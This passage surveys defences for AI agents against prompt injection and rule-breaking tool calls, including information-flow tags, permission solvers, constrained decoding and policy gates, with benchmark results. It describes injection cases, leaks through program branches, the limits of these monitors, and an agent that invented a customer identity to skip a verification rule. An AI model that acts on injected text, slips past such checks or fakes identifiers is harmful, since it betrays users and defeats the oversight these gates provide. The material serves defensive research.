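Sometimes the designer can reduce an argument to a short list of possible values. If the task is to send this month's invoices to the accounting department, the assistant can start a separate reader for each file and accept only "yes" or "no" from it. A malicious file can then still be sent as an invoice, but it can't affect any other file. An address has too many possible values for this, so the assistant needs a rule about which ones are acceptable. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) also checks arguments separately from the choice of tool.

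### Tracking where each value came from

CaMeL's interpreter attaches two tags to every value. According to Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, one tag records the value's sources and the other records who may read it. A value that the program calculates from others inherits their tags:

| Value | Source | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| notes | The meeting notes | No |
| address | The reader's answer, drawn from the notes | No |
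| title | The reader's answer, drawn from the notes | No |
| document | The drive, using an untrusted title | No |

Before each call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that looks at the call, its arguments and their tags and returns "allow" or "deny". In Willison's example, reading an email is always allowed, but sending one requires a trusted recipient. In Bob's case, the address came from the notes, so the interpreter stops and can ask the user to approve it.

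The tag doesn't show whether the address is correct. Bob's real address would have the same tag as the attacker's, so the interpreter would also stop for his unless the user had already listed it as trusted. If the user had typed the address in the request, the planner would have copied it into the program, where it would count as trusted.

The attacker could also change the title instead of the address, so that Bob receives a list of salaries. The tag for readers can prevent this if Bob isn't allowed to see that file, but if he is allowed, he receives the wrong document.

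Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use the same two kinds of tag in FIDES, a Microsoft system. When the assistant combines values, only people who may read all of them may read the result. For example, if Ana, Bob and Chen may read one file and Ana and Dev may read another, only Ana may read a summary of both.

These tags are harder to maintain in an ordinary assistant, where one model reads everything and chooses every action. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes how models paraphrase, summarise and translate what they read, so there may be no copied text to follow. Untrusted text can also influence which tool the model uses next without appearing in the call. CaMeL does not need to trace these influences inside a model because it treats the reader's whole answer as untrusted whenever the input was untrusted.

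The tags can still miss untrusted data that only affects which branch the program takes. Suppose the program sends a client "Yes" or "No", depending on whether the reader finds that Bob wants to postpone the meeting. Injected text could make the reader answer "yes" exactly when the notes mention layoffs. The planner wrote both messages, so neither has an untrusted tag, but the one the client receives reveals whether the notes mention layoffs. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* proves that tags which follow data but not branches fail for a program of this kind. The interpreter could also tag everything inside the branch, but it would then block more legitimate calls. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues more broadly that designers often relax the tracking to keep a system usable, and that reviewers find these exceptions hard to check.

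### Attacks stopped and tasks finished

Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks in banking, travel, Slack messaging and office work. Each task also has versions in which a tool returns text containing an attack, 629 in all. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote, in a passage Willison quotes, that CaMeL "effectively solves" the benchmark.

Later tests support this for security but not for usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, tested an adapted version of CaMeL on the whole benchmark. None of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it finished only 29 of the 97 tasks without attacks and 195 of the 629 with them. The rival system finished 59 and 356. The adaptation may have hurt CaMeL, because Nikolaou and colleagues found that it completed 49 of the 97 tasks without attacks using a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

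Nikolaou and colleagues also ran their own extension of CaMeL on the same tasks, and the results help explain the failures. In 22 tasks, both systems ran a program that didn't do what the user wanted, which the researchers expect a better planning model to help with. In another 17, both systems blocked the program for breaking a policy, although no attacker was involved. If the assistant asked for approval instead of blocking, it would have to ask in at least one task in six. Willison worries that people who are constantly asked for approval will start approving everything.

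The planner also has to write code for data it hasn't seen. An ordinary assistant can look at a tool's output and work out its format, but CaMeL's planner has to know the format in advance. The system in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of assistants, completed a reasonable number of tasks only after it was given full descriptions of every tool's output. The paper describes adding these as modest work that designers do once for each set of tools. CaMeL was also much slower than simpler defences in tests reported in *ToolFence* (2026), partly because its programs are longer than ordinary tool calls.

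FIDES blocked every AgentDojo attack when Costa and colleagues gave it suitable policies. With the policies off, attacks got through FIDES and every other planner they tested, so hiding untrusted text from the planner was not enough alone. With the policies on, FIDES completed 8 percent more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16 percent more when both used o1, a model trained to reason at length.

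### Checking the program before it runs

CaMeL's interpreter checks each call only when it reaches that call, so a long program can run many steps before a policy stops it. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program before it runs. It turns the program into a finite-state machine, labels each step with the tools and tags involved, and uses a model checker to test every path against rules written in temporal logic.

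In one example, the program reads a Slack channel, gets Bob's address from the reader and sends him a message. The rule is that every message must have a trusted recipient. The model checker finds that the last step breaks the rule, and CaMeLoT rejects the program before making any calls. It then sends the planner a description of the failing path and prompts it for a corrected program.

Checking the whole program can also enforce some liveness properties, such as Ray's example of a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. A gate that decides on one call at a time can't enforce this rule without sometimes blocking legitimate payments, because it must decide on a payment before it knows whether a confirmation will follow, and the payment can't be undone. CaMeLoT can reject a program in which some path has a payment but no confirmation, though it can't ensure that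 the confirmation will succeed when the program runs.

Nikolaou and colleagues tested seven rules for an assistant that handles security alerts, such as a rule that every ticket it opens must later be resolved or passed on. They wrote an unsafe program for each rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven programs, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They expected this difference because they had chosen rules that CaMeL can't easily express. CaMeLoT could fully reproduce only 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for AgentDojo, because some depend on facts that are unknown until the program runs, such as who has access to a shared file. It therefore works alongside CaMeL's checks.

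### An assistant that never reads the results

The simplest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe is the action selector. The language model translates the user's request into one or more actions from a fixed list, and never receives what the actions return. For example, a shop's customer-service assistant might be able to fetch a link to the customer's last order, or direct the customer to the pages for changing a password or payment details. An instruction hidden in the order data therefore can't affect the model.

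Some actions on the list may have blanks, such as the product name in a database query, but the model can fill them only from the request. The design therefore protects the arguments as well as the choice of action, without tags. It doesn't protect against a malicious request, so each action on the list has to be safe for any customer to use.

An action selector couldn't handle the request about Bob, because it would have to read the notes to find out which document he wanted. The designer could add an action that sends the latest notes to everyone who attended, with ordinary software looking up the addresses, but would have to anticipate every such request. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found the same limit with an assistant that organises files. If the user asks for all tax-related PDFs, an assistant restricted to ready-made commands loses most of the benefit of a language model, which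 can recognise a tax document from its contents.

### Permissions that can grow only with approval

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets an ordinary assistant choose each step after reading the results of earlier ones, but checks every tool call against a list of permission rules. Each rule allows or forbids a tool when its arguments meet certain conditions, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. A blocked call returns an error message, so the assistant can try something else.

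A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the assistant learns more. In Shi and colleagues' example, the user asks the assistant to carry out the instructions in a certain email:

| What the assistant has learned | Proposed change to the permissions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user's request | Allow a search for that email | Starting rules |
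| The email asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account | Allow reading emails, looking up the account and posting to Slack | Needs approval |
| The name of the user's Slack account | Allow posts to that account only | Takes effect automatically |
| One of the recent emails says to forward the inbox to a stranger | Possibly allow sending email | Needs approval, which the user can refuse |

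Let A(P) be the set of calls that the rules P allow. New rules P′ take effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that they allow nothing the old rules didn't. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can hold together, tests this by looking for a call that P′ allows and P doesn't. The permissions can therefore only shrink between approvals, even if the injected email fools the model that proposes the changes.

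On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 percent and completed about as many tasks as an unprotected assistant. The starting rules alone reduced the share to 2.5 percent. In the main test, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user, so the 1.0 percent result depended on the language model's proposals, not on the solver's guarantee. When a person reviewed the starting rules and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6 percent of the changes were expansions, so the reviewer had little to do.

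*SecureClaw* reports a weaker result for Progent, with at least 20 of the 629 attacks (3.2 percent) succeeding. But Progent completed 59 of the 97 tasks without attacks, twice as many as CaMeL. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for relying on a language model to filter out malicious instructions when it updates the rules. The solver removes this weakness only if someone rejects bad expansions of the rules.

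Progent's rules apply to the arguments but not to where they came from. In the example, the assistant is allowed to post any text to the user's Slack account, so an injected email could still falsify the summary. Shi and colleagues also exclude from their scope attacks that stay within the permissions, such as text that persuades a shopping assistant to prefer the attacker's product.

### Tasks that no advance plan can serve

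In Shi and colleagues' example, the assistant can't know that the task involves Slack until it has read the email, so it might need to choose its steps as it goes. Costa and colleagues give a similar example, a request to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app, where one task may be to book a table and another to pay a bill.

They call a task data independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final response would solve it whatever the data contained. If S(d) is the set of sequences that solve the task when the data is d, and D is the set of possible data, the condition is

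⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D.

Any other task is data dependent. CaMeL can still do many of these tasks, because its program can leave a blank for the reader to fill, repeat a step for every item on a list, or choose between branches. For example, it can email all the user's regular collaborators without knowing in advance who they are. But the planner has to write every branch beforehand, and it can't anticipate everything a to-do item might require. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the same difficulty with an assistant that answers questions from a database. If the assistant can't see a query's results, it can't judge whether they answer the question or whether it needs another query.

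FIDES handles some of these tasks by tracking where data came from and hiding a tool's result from the planner only if reading it would restrict what the planner can do next. If only the user can add items to the to-do list, the planner can read them and choose its next steps freely. If strangers can add items, a reader can extract answers in a fixed format, such as a date or a yes or no. The planner can also read the items in full, but the policy would then stop it from sending an email to an outside address.

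## A language model that can write only permitted tokens

FIDES can limit its reader to answers in a fixed format. A model prompted to use such a format may still write a paragraph. Constrained decoding guarantees the format by masking, at each step, the tokens that would break it.

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the model's vocabulary is a finite list of them, about 128,000 for Llama 3.1. At each step the model gives every token a probability. A program can mask the forbidden tokens, as AlphaZero masks illegal moves, without needing a list of all possible texts.

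### One tool call, token by token

Suppose a file assistant may call `archive_file` and `delete_draft` but not `delete_file`. With made-up probabilities, it might write a function name like this:

| Text so far | Model's probabilities | Tokens the mask allows | Probabilities after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | delete 0.60, archive 0.30, move 0.10 | delete, archive | delete 0.67, archive 0.33 |
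| delete | _file 0.98, _draft 0.02 | _draft | _draft 1 |
| archive | _file 0.96, _folder 0.04 | _file | _file 1 |

An automaton computes the mask. Its state records how much of a permitted name the model has written. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* defines the tokens allowed in state q as

V_valid(q) = {w ∈ V : δ*(q, w) ∈ Q_live},

where V is the vocabulary and δ*(q, w) is the state that the automaton reaches by reading the token w. Q_live contains the live states, from which some further text would complete a permitted output. "Delete" leads to a live state because "_draft" can follow it. After "delete", the token "_file" does not.

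Live states are like the drone's winning region, except that no outside disturbance like the wind can change the text. The mask never excludes every token. As Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, a vocabulary includes all common single characters, so the model can always spell out a valid continuation. But the guarantee covers only finished outputs, and a length limit can still cut off a call before it is complete.

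This assistant cannot write a call to `delete_file`, no matter what an injected email contains, just as SayCan could not plan a skill missing from its list.

### Making the mask fast

The simplest program tests the whole vocabulary before every token. Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, do this testing in advance and store the list of allowed tokens for each state of the automaton. The program then only has to look up the list for the current state. In their example, the output must be a decimal number and the vocabulary is "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, the stored list contains everything except "A". After ".2" it contains only "42" and "1", because a number can have only one decimal point.

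This doesn't work directly for JSON, the bracketed text format that many tools take as input, because its brackets can nest to any depth. The program has to keep a stack of the open structures, and there are infinitely many possible stacks. For example, a token made of a closing quotation mark and a closing brace is valid if the text string is in an object, but not if it is in a list.

Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2024) found in *XGrammar* that few tokens cause this problem. With Llama 3.1 and a JSON grammar, checking 1,134 of the 128,000 tokens required the whole stack, and further analysis of the grammar reduced that to 120. XGrammar stores the answers for the other tokens and checks the stack-dependent ones on the main processor while the graphics chip runs the model. In one test, each output token took 6.3 milliseconds with XGrammar and 6.2 without it.

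Preparing grammars can also slow down assistants with many tools, because each request may offer a different set of functions and so need a new grammar. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reuses the parts that different grammars share and computes much of the rest only when the model reaches it. It prepared grammars for tool calls in about 10 milliseconds, compared with more than 1,000 for XGrammar. It lets the model write ordinary text until a function's opening tag appears, then applies the grammar for that function's arguments. On four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the total time was within 6 percent of the time without any constraint. The relative slowdown is probably smaller for larger models, which take longer to produce each token.

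### The wrong branch

The mask in the file assistant's example makes the model favor a call it would otherwise rarely write. Without the mask, the model writes the forbidden `delete_file` 58.8 percent of the time, the permitted `archive_file` 28.8 percent and the permitted `delete_draft` 1.2 percent. `archive_file` is therefore 24 times as likely as `delete_draft`. With the mask, the model writes `delete_draft` two times in three. "Delete" has a high probability only because it begins `delete_file`. Once the model has written "delete", the mask leaves "_draft" as the only way to continue.

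Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this distortion in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They prompted a model to write a string of 0s and 1s that ends in 1, which it did about 90 percent of the time. Their grammar permitted 00000 and every five-digit string that starts with 1. With the mask, only 30 percent of the strings ended in 1, because whenever the model started with 0 it could only write 00000.

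In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculate the exact effect of masking on a model that picks each digit at random. The grammar permits 17 strings, all equally likely under the model, so 00000 should make up 1 in 17 permitted outputs on average. With masking, it makes up half.

The simplest exact remedy is rejection sampling, which *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* describes as drawing complete outputs and discarding the invalid ones. It would discard 70 percent of outputs in the file example, and might discard nearly all of them if the format were long and strict.

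### Weighting each token by its future

Park and colleagues calculate what the probabilities should be. If s is the text so far and w is a possible next token, then

Q(w | s) ∝ P(w | s) · c(sw),

where P is the model's own probability and c(sw) is the probability that the model, writing freely after sw, would end with a permitted output. An ordinary mask replaces c with 1 whenever a permitted ending is possible at all. In the file example, c is 0.02 after "delete" and 0.96 after "archive". The weights are 0.60 × 0.02 = 0.012 and 0.30 × 0.96 = 0.288, so the model should choose "delete" 4 percent of the time.

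Calculating c exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of every possible continuation, so Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, estimates it from earlier outputs. The first attempt uses an ordinary mask. If the model writes `delete_draft`, ASAp records that the mask blocked 98 percent of the probability after "delete" and lowers c there from 1 to 0.02. On the next attempt, the weights are 0.012 for "delete" and 0.30 for "archive", which ASAp has not tried, so the chance of choosing "delete" falls to 3.8 percent.

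They prove that these estimates are never too low and approach the true values as the number of outputs grows. But on some of their tasks, the results had barely improved after 2,000 outputs. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* explains that ASAp has to encounter each error before it can account for it, and the number of possible errors grows exponentially with the length of the text.

Özgü and colleagues avoid the repeated attempts with SHIM, a small model that predicts c from the state of the grammar's parser and the candidate token. They train it once per grammar on 1,000 unconstrained outputs, each labelled by whether it fits the grammar. They then compared three methods on 14 grammars for short logical expressions. The distance is a standard measure (KL divergence) of how far the outputs depart from the model's own preferences among permitted outputs, and zero is a perfect match:

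| Method | Average distance | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary masking | 0.16 | 2.97 |
| ASAp, limited to 100 outputs per grammar | 0.35 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, simplest version with all its inputs | 0.04 | 2.52 |

The limit of 100 outputs put ASAp at a disadvantage, but it was already by far the slowest method. On a full grammar for database queries, it took about 84 minutes to produce one output, while SHIM took 3 to 4 seconds. SHIM's advantage was less consistent on this grammar, and ordinary masking came closest to the model's relative probabilities for permitted outputs on one of the four queries. All these results come from one model, Mistral-7B.

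### Does a strict format make answers worse?

Masking produces more outputs that a program can read. In Dong and colleagues' tests, it raised the share of outputs with correct syntax from 62 to 100 percent for function calls and from 80 to 100 percent for XML code. Without the mask, the model often added explanations or used the wrong type of value. These figures don't show whether the model made the right calls.

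Park and colleagues checked answers on small programming problems. ASAp, which corrects the distortion, could solve nearly the same set of problems as ordinary masking. The share of correct attempts differed much more. On one problem, ASAp was right in 1,588 of 2,000 attempts and ordinary masking in 12. On another, ASAp was right in 69 and ordinary masking in 363. The distortion may favour a wrong answer or, by luck, the right one.

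Li and colleagues report a more obvious failure. When they ran a masking library called llguidance, one small model produced empty outputs and another drifted from English into other languages. The library competes with their own, and the fault may lie in how it connected to the server that ran the models.

Under Park and colleagues' formula, the mask doesn't change the model's preferences among permitted outputs if c is the same for every permitted token. It can distort them when a likely first token leads mostly to forbidden text, as "delete" does. A designer can reduce that risk by listing the permitted functions in the prompt, so that the model seldom begins a forbidden name.

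### From syntax to types

A grammar can guarantee that a program has matching brackets, but not that it makes sense. Most programming languages also have type rules, which forbid operations such as calling a number as if it were a function. Mündler and colleagues found that in programs language models had written in TypeScript, a common language for websites, an average of 94 percent of the errors that prevented compilation were type errors and 6 percent were syntax errors.

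In one of their examples, the variable `num` holds a number, and the model has written `parseInt(num`. The function `parseInt` requires text as its first argument. The model could continue in several ways:

| Next piece of code | Syntax mask | Type mask | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | Rejects | Rejects | The bracket is still open |
| `ber` | Allows | Rejects | No variable has the name `number` |
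| `()` | Allows | Rejects | A number is not a function |
| `, 10)` | Allows | Rejects | The first argument would be a number |
| `.toString()` | Allows | Allows | It turns the number into text |

Without the type mask, the model CodeLlama 34B wrote `, 10)`, and the program didn't compile. With the type mask, it chose `.toString()`.

To supply this mask, Mündler and colleagues' automaton has to determine whether a fragment can still become a valid program. An ordinary compiler cannot do this, because it checks complete programs and would reject any unfinished one. When the automaton reaches `num`, it searches through the operations available on a number, then those available on each result, until it finds a chain whose final result is text. A token passes only if it keeps such a chain possible.

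They built the method for a large part of TypeScript and tested it on models with 2 to 34 billion parameters. It more than halved compilation errors when the models wrote programs or translated them from another language. The number of programs that worked correctly rose by only 3.5 to 5.5 percent, so a model that had solved 60 of 100 problems would solve about 63. This smaller gain is unsurprising, because a program can obey every type rule and still compute the wrong answer. The models also got 37 percent better at repairing programs that didn't compile.

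### Rules about the order of calls

Type rules apply within one program, but an assistant's rules often depend on what it did earlier in a conversation. For example, a shop may require its assistant to verify a customer before giving that customer a refund:

for every step j, if refund(x) happens at j, then verify(x) happened at some step i < j.

Agent-C, a system Kamath and colleagues published in 2025, enforces rules like this while the model generates a tool call. Ray says it combines constrained generation with an SMT solver, the kind of program Progent uses to compare permissions. He classes it among the gates that can replace a forbidden action with a permitted one.

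Suppose the assistant has verified Ana and the model begins a refund for Bob. The solver tests whether the history so far, followed by refund(Bob), can satisfy the rule. It can't, so the model has to write something else, such as verify(Bob). A finite automaton would need to record separately for each possible customer whether the assistant has verified them, whereas the solver treats the customer as a variable.

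Anand and colleagues note that people have to write these rules by hand, and that such guards cannot interpret tool results written in ordinary language. If the identity check returns "the name matches but the date of birth looks wrong", the solver cannot determine whether the assistant has verified Bob.

One version of the MENTOR system masks the tokens of unsafe tool calls and raises the probability of those that advance the task. This version needs access to the model's probabilities, which companies don't always provide for models they host. Without that access, a shield can only check finished tool calls.

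### Harm in perfect form

Willard and Louf asked a small model, GPT-2, what year Noam Chomsky was born. Without a constraint, it wrote "about 1895". When a mask limited the answer to years in the 1900s, it wrote 1952. That answer has the right form but is still wrong, because Chomsky was born in 1928.

The grammar doesn't prevent harmful requests either. The file assistant can still write `delete_draft("thesis")`, which fits the grammar, when that draft is the only copy. The grammar restricts only the form of a call, so it can't enforce Weld and Etzioni's rule about files on disk or tape, which restricts a call's effects. A solver could enforce that rule during generation, but only with a reliable record of which files have copies.

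Free text is even harder to constrain. Dong and colleagues observe that nearly every token is valid inside a JSON string. So when an assistant writes the body of an email in such a string, the mask excludes almost nothing, even though a threat or a customer's medical history would appear there. Blocking particular words would not help much, because the model can say the same thing in other words.

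Ray compares three rules for an assistant that handles email and payments. A program can check exactly whether payments to one person have passed a daily limit, and whether the user has withdrawn permission to send anything. The third rule forbids sending personal information to people who are not on an approved list. A program can check whether the recipient is on the list, but deciding whether the text contains personal information requires a fallible judge, such as another language model.

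## Customer-service agents whose tool calls are checked against written rules

Companies write refund policies and travel manuals for their staff, so somebody has to translate them into formal rules before a gate can check an assistant's tool calls. The translation may change what the policy means. Even a correct rule only blocks a forbidden call, and the assistant must still find a permitted way to finish the customer's request.

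### From a manual to a blocked call

Anand and colleagues use a short manual for business trips to illustrate every step of their MENTOR system. Under the manual, the assistant must check the distance before any booking, must not book a flight of under 500 kilometres, and may book business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seat is available. A refund policy has much the same structure. It requires certain steps first, excludes certain cases and limits the details of a refund.

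For a trip from x to y, the first rule becomes

¬book(x, y) W check-distance(x, y).

The symbol W means "weak until". The assistant cannot book until it has checked the distance, and can never book if it never checks. Because the rule names the route, a distance check for Toronto to Chicago does not permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal. The second rule becomes

always (short(x, y) → always ¬book-flight(x, y)).

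The third rule restricts an argument of the call, so an SMT solver handles it:

class = business → urgent(x, y) ∧ no-economy-seat(x, y).

An assistant that checked the distance and then stopped would break none of these rules, so the formal version also requires that a booking for the requested route eventually succeeds. Anand and colleagues call this requirement an open duty until it is met. Blocking actions can't normally enforce a liveness property like this one, but MENTOR can because the assistant has to call `done` to end the task. MENTOR blocks that call while a duty is open, which enforces the safety property "no `done` before a successful booking". After a set number of calls, MENTOR lets the assistant stop anyway.

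Suppose a user asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago and gives no urgent reason:

| Proposed call | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Book a train | Block | No distance check yet |
| Book a flight | Block | No distance check yet |
| Check the distance | Allow | The result is 700 km, so flights are permitted |
| Book a business-class flight | Block | The trip is not urgent |
| Book an economy flight | Allow | The booking succeeds and closes the open duty |

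MENTOR finds the unsafe calls in advance by solving a game like the drone's, with the tools' responses in place of the wind. A call is unsafe if it breaks a rule or makes a later violation unavoidable.

The request and some tool results are in ordinary language, so a language model called the labeler first turns them into structured facts. It records the route, the class and the lack of an urgent reason, and gives the distance result a label such as "500 km or more". An ordinary program then decides whether to allow the booking. If the labeler gave that label to a 450-kilometre route, the program would apply the second rule correctly and still allow a forbidden flight.

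### Hand-written, extracted and translated rules

*AgentSpec* (2025) describes a small language in which people write the rules themselves. Each rule consists of an event, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent makes a financial transaction, a rule can check whether the amount is above a limit and, if so, ask the user for confirmation. According to Dantas and colleagues, AgentSpec prevented more than 90 percent of unsafe executions by agents that run code, and all hazardous actions in tests with household agents. Each rule took milliseconds to check. Results like these depend on someone having written a rule for each hazard in the test.

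*ShieldAgent* (2025) describes a gate that extracts its rules from policy documents. When an agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent collects the rules for that kind of action and the yes-or-no facts they depend on, such as whether the customer has confirmed. A language model plans how to check each fact, using plans that worked in similar cases as examples.

ShieldAgent combines the facts using a Markov logic network, which gives each rule a weight. An outcome that breaks a rule of weight w is e^w times less likely than an otherwise identical outcome that satisfies it, or about 20 times less likely for a weight of 3. Weights are useful when a document is vague, but a weighted rule is not a strict prohibition, because other rules can outweigh it. ShieldAgent's benchmark has 3,110 cases and labels the policies that apply to each one, so researchers can check both a decision and the reason for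 it.

MENTOR uses three language models to translate the whole manual into formal rules. The first writes the rules, and the second writes example runs and marks each as following or breaking the manual. A program then applies the rules to the examples and reports any disagreements. The first model can revise its rules or contest a mark, and the third settles disputes. Anand and colleagues say that agreement on the examples does not prove the translation correct. Both models could, for instance, misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. The team used Claude Opus 5 for all three roles, and the agents followed the manuals less reliably when weaker models did the translating.

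### How often a translation keeps its meaning

Dantas and colleagues call translation the bottleneck for the whole field. Their main figure is that only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of translations from ordinary language into PDDL kept their meaning on the benchmark in *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). The lower score is GPT-4o's without special training, and the higher is Gemma 2 27B's after training on the benchmark's examples.

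The benchmark has 145,918 descriptions of three simple planning problems: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. The model receives the PDDL description of the actions and has to write the starting state and the goal. Suppose block 2 is on block 3 and the task is to turn the tower over, so the goal should be to have block 3 on block 2. If the model writes that block 2 is on block 3, the file is still valid, and a planner solves it at once because the goal is already true.

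Zuo and colleagues built a checker that compares the meaning of two files. It adds every fact that must hold whenever the goal is reached, turns each file into a graph, and tests whether the graphs match. Of GPT-4o's files, 96.1 percent were valid and 94.4 percent were solvable, but only 24.8 percent were correct.

The models often declared types for the objects, which other versions of these problems require but the tested versions don't have. Accuracy rose sharply when the checker ignored this mistake, so many of the errors had little to do with understanding English. The benchmark tests starting states and goals, not rules about what an agent must never do.

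Newer models have done much better on a different test. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models on goals that video-game testers had written informally. All six translated more than 92 percent of the goals correctly, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96 percent. The researchers had refined their prompt through repeated experiments, and the tasks differ from Zuo and colleagues', so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from better models.

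Even 96 percent accuracy may be too low for a whole manual. If its errors were independent, a system with that accuracy would translate all 20 rules in a set correctly only 44 percent of the time.

Dantas and colleagues give the 24.8 to 34.2 percent figure their lowest certainty rating, "very low", which means larger studies would probably find a substantially different number. Seven of the nine main claims they assess have this rating.

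### Safe success in a simulated shop and airline

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a gate that checks a customer-service agent's tool calls. It used τ-bench, in which an agent is given a written policy to follow, talks to a simulated customer, and changes records in an airline's or a shop's database. The benchmark counts a task as completed if the database ends in the right state, so an agent can skip the identity check and still be counted as successful.

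Sah and colleagues separate the two kinds of success. Let Rᵢ be 1 if the agent completes task i, and let Vᵢ be 1 if it breaks at least one rule on the way. The safe success rate over n tasks is

(1/n) Σᵢ Rᵢ (1 − Vᵢ).

They tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks. Each model ran in three designs. In the first, it called tools directly. In the second, the same model also acted as a planner and as a verifier that could reject a call and explain why. In the third, the verifier's prompt also contained the policy's rules. With three runs of each task, this made 2,970 runs. The table compares the first and third designs:

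| Model and tasks | Verifier with the rules | Completed | Completed safely | Completed unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | No | 22.7% | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | Yes | 23.3% | 0.0% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | No | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | Yes | 21.5% | 0.6% | 20.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | No | 28.7% | 0.7% | 28.0% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | Yes | 25.3% | 4.7% | 20.7% |
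| GLM-4-9B, retail | No | 4.9% | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | Yes | 5.5% | 2.9% | 2.6% |

Sah and colleagues report that the verifiers intercepted up to 94 percent of forbidden calls. But the highest safe success rate in any setting was 5.3 percent, for GLM-4-9B on the airline tasks with the verifier that did not have the rules.

The most common violation was inventing an identifier. In one retail run without a verifier, the customer hesitated to share details, so GPT-OSS-20B looked up "John Doe" with the ZIP code 12345. The simulated shop accepted the name, and the run counted as a success. An audit found invented identifiers in 93.7 percent of this model's retail runs. However, the verifier or the tools stopped something in at most half of the retail runs that had a verifier. The 94 percent figure must therefore leave out many of the invented identifiers.

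Sah and colleagues found that agents rarely recovered after the verifier rejected a call. In most settings, at most about a fifth of blocked runs ended in success. In one airline task where the agent did recover, it had proposed changing a flight before verifying the customer. After the verifier rejected the call, the agent asked for a passport number, or an email address and ZIP code, and then finished the task safely.

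That rate is close to what these models achieved without any block. Across both designs with a verifier, runs with no rejections or tool errors succeeded 21.3 percent of the time, and runs with rejections but no tool errors succeeded 18.7 percent of the time. Longer conversations did not help much either. In a separate test on retail tasks, raising the limit from 15 to 30 turns increased GPT-OSS-20B's success rate from 3.2 to 5.2 percent, and raising it to 80 turns brought no further improvement.

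Dantas and colleagues attribute the low safe success rate to agents finding other unsafe routes after a block. The table gives little support for this, because safe success was already close to zero without a verifier, and unsafe successes were about as common with or without one. The study shows that having a small model check its own calls does not make a weak agent safe, but not that blocking makes an agent less safe.

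The "tax" in the title refers to the extra tokens that checking uses. The designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as direct tool calls. Sah and colleagues propose replacing part of the verifier with an ordinary program that rejects any identifier that does not appear in an earlier tool result. Both this program and CaMeL's source tags are used to check where a value came from rather than whether it looks plausible.

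Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for the verifier tax as very low in certainty, because it comes from one study of one kind of task. They cite related results from another benchmark, where the best agent completed fewer than 40 percent of web, mobile and household tasks while obeying every safety rule. Stronger models can do much better with a different kind of gate. Dantas and colleagues report that Agent-C, which steers the model towards a permitted call as the model writes, raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7 to 100 percent and its task completion from 66.1 to 70.6 percent.

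### Telling the agent what to do next

MENTOR also sends the agent feedback on its calls. When it blocks the train booking in the Toronto example, it sends the rule the agent broke and the call to make first, which is the distance check. When it allows a call but a duty remains open, it sends a reminder.

Anand and colleagues tested this on retail and airline tasks that they adapted from τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench. Their score is the chance that all five attempts at a task succeed, which is a strict standard. An agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time would score only about 33 percent. The results for two commercial models were:

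| Model | Tasks | No shield | With MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | Retail | 21% | 40% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Airline | 34% | 61% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Retail | 23% | 26% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Airline | 55% | 64% |

Haiku's gain on retail tasks is smaller than the statistical uncertainty. GPT-5.4 mini gained much more but still failed at least one attempt in five on most retail tasks.

On the same retail tasks, the open model Gemma 4 scored 16 percent with no shield, 19 percent with AgentSpec, 21 percent with Progent and 40 percent with MENTOR. AgentSpec used rules from MENTOR's own translation process, so the difference between AgentSpec and MENTOR comes mainly from how they apply the rules. Anand and colleagues say agents with the rival systems often repeated blocked calls because nothing told them how to proceed.

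The MENTOR researchers built this test set, but MENTOR also helped on another group's benchmark of bank and healthcare tasks. With MENTOR, Llama 3.1's score on the bank tasks rose from 0 to 76 percent, and Qwen3.6's rose from 82 to 90 percent.

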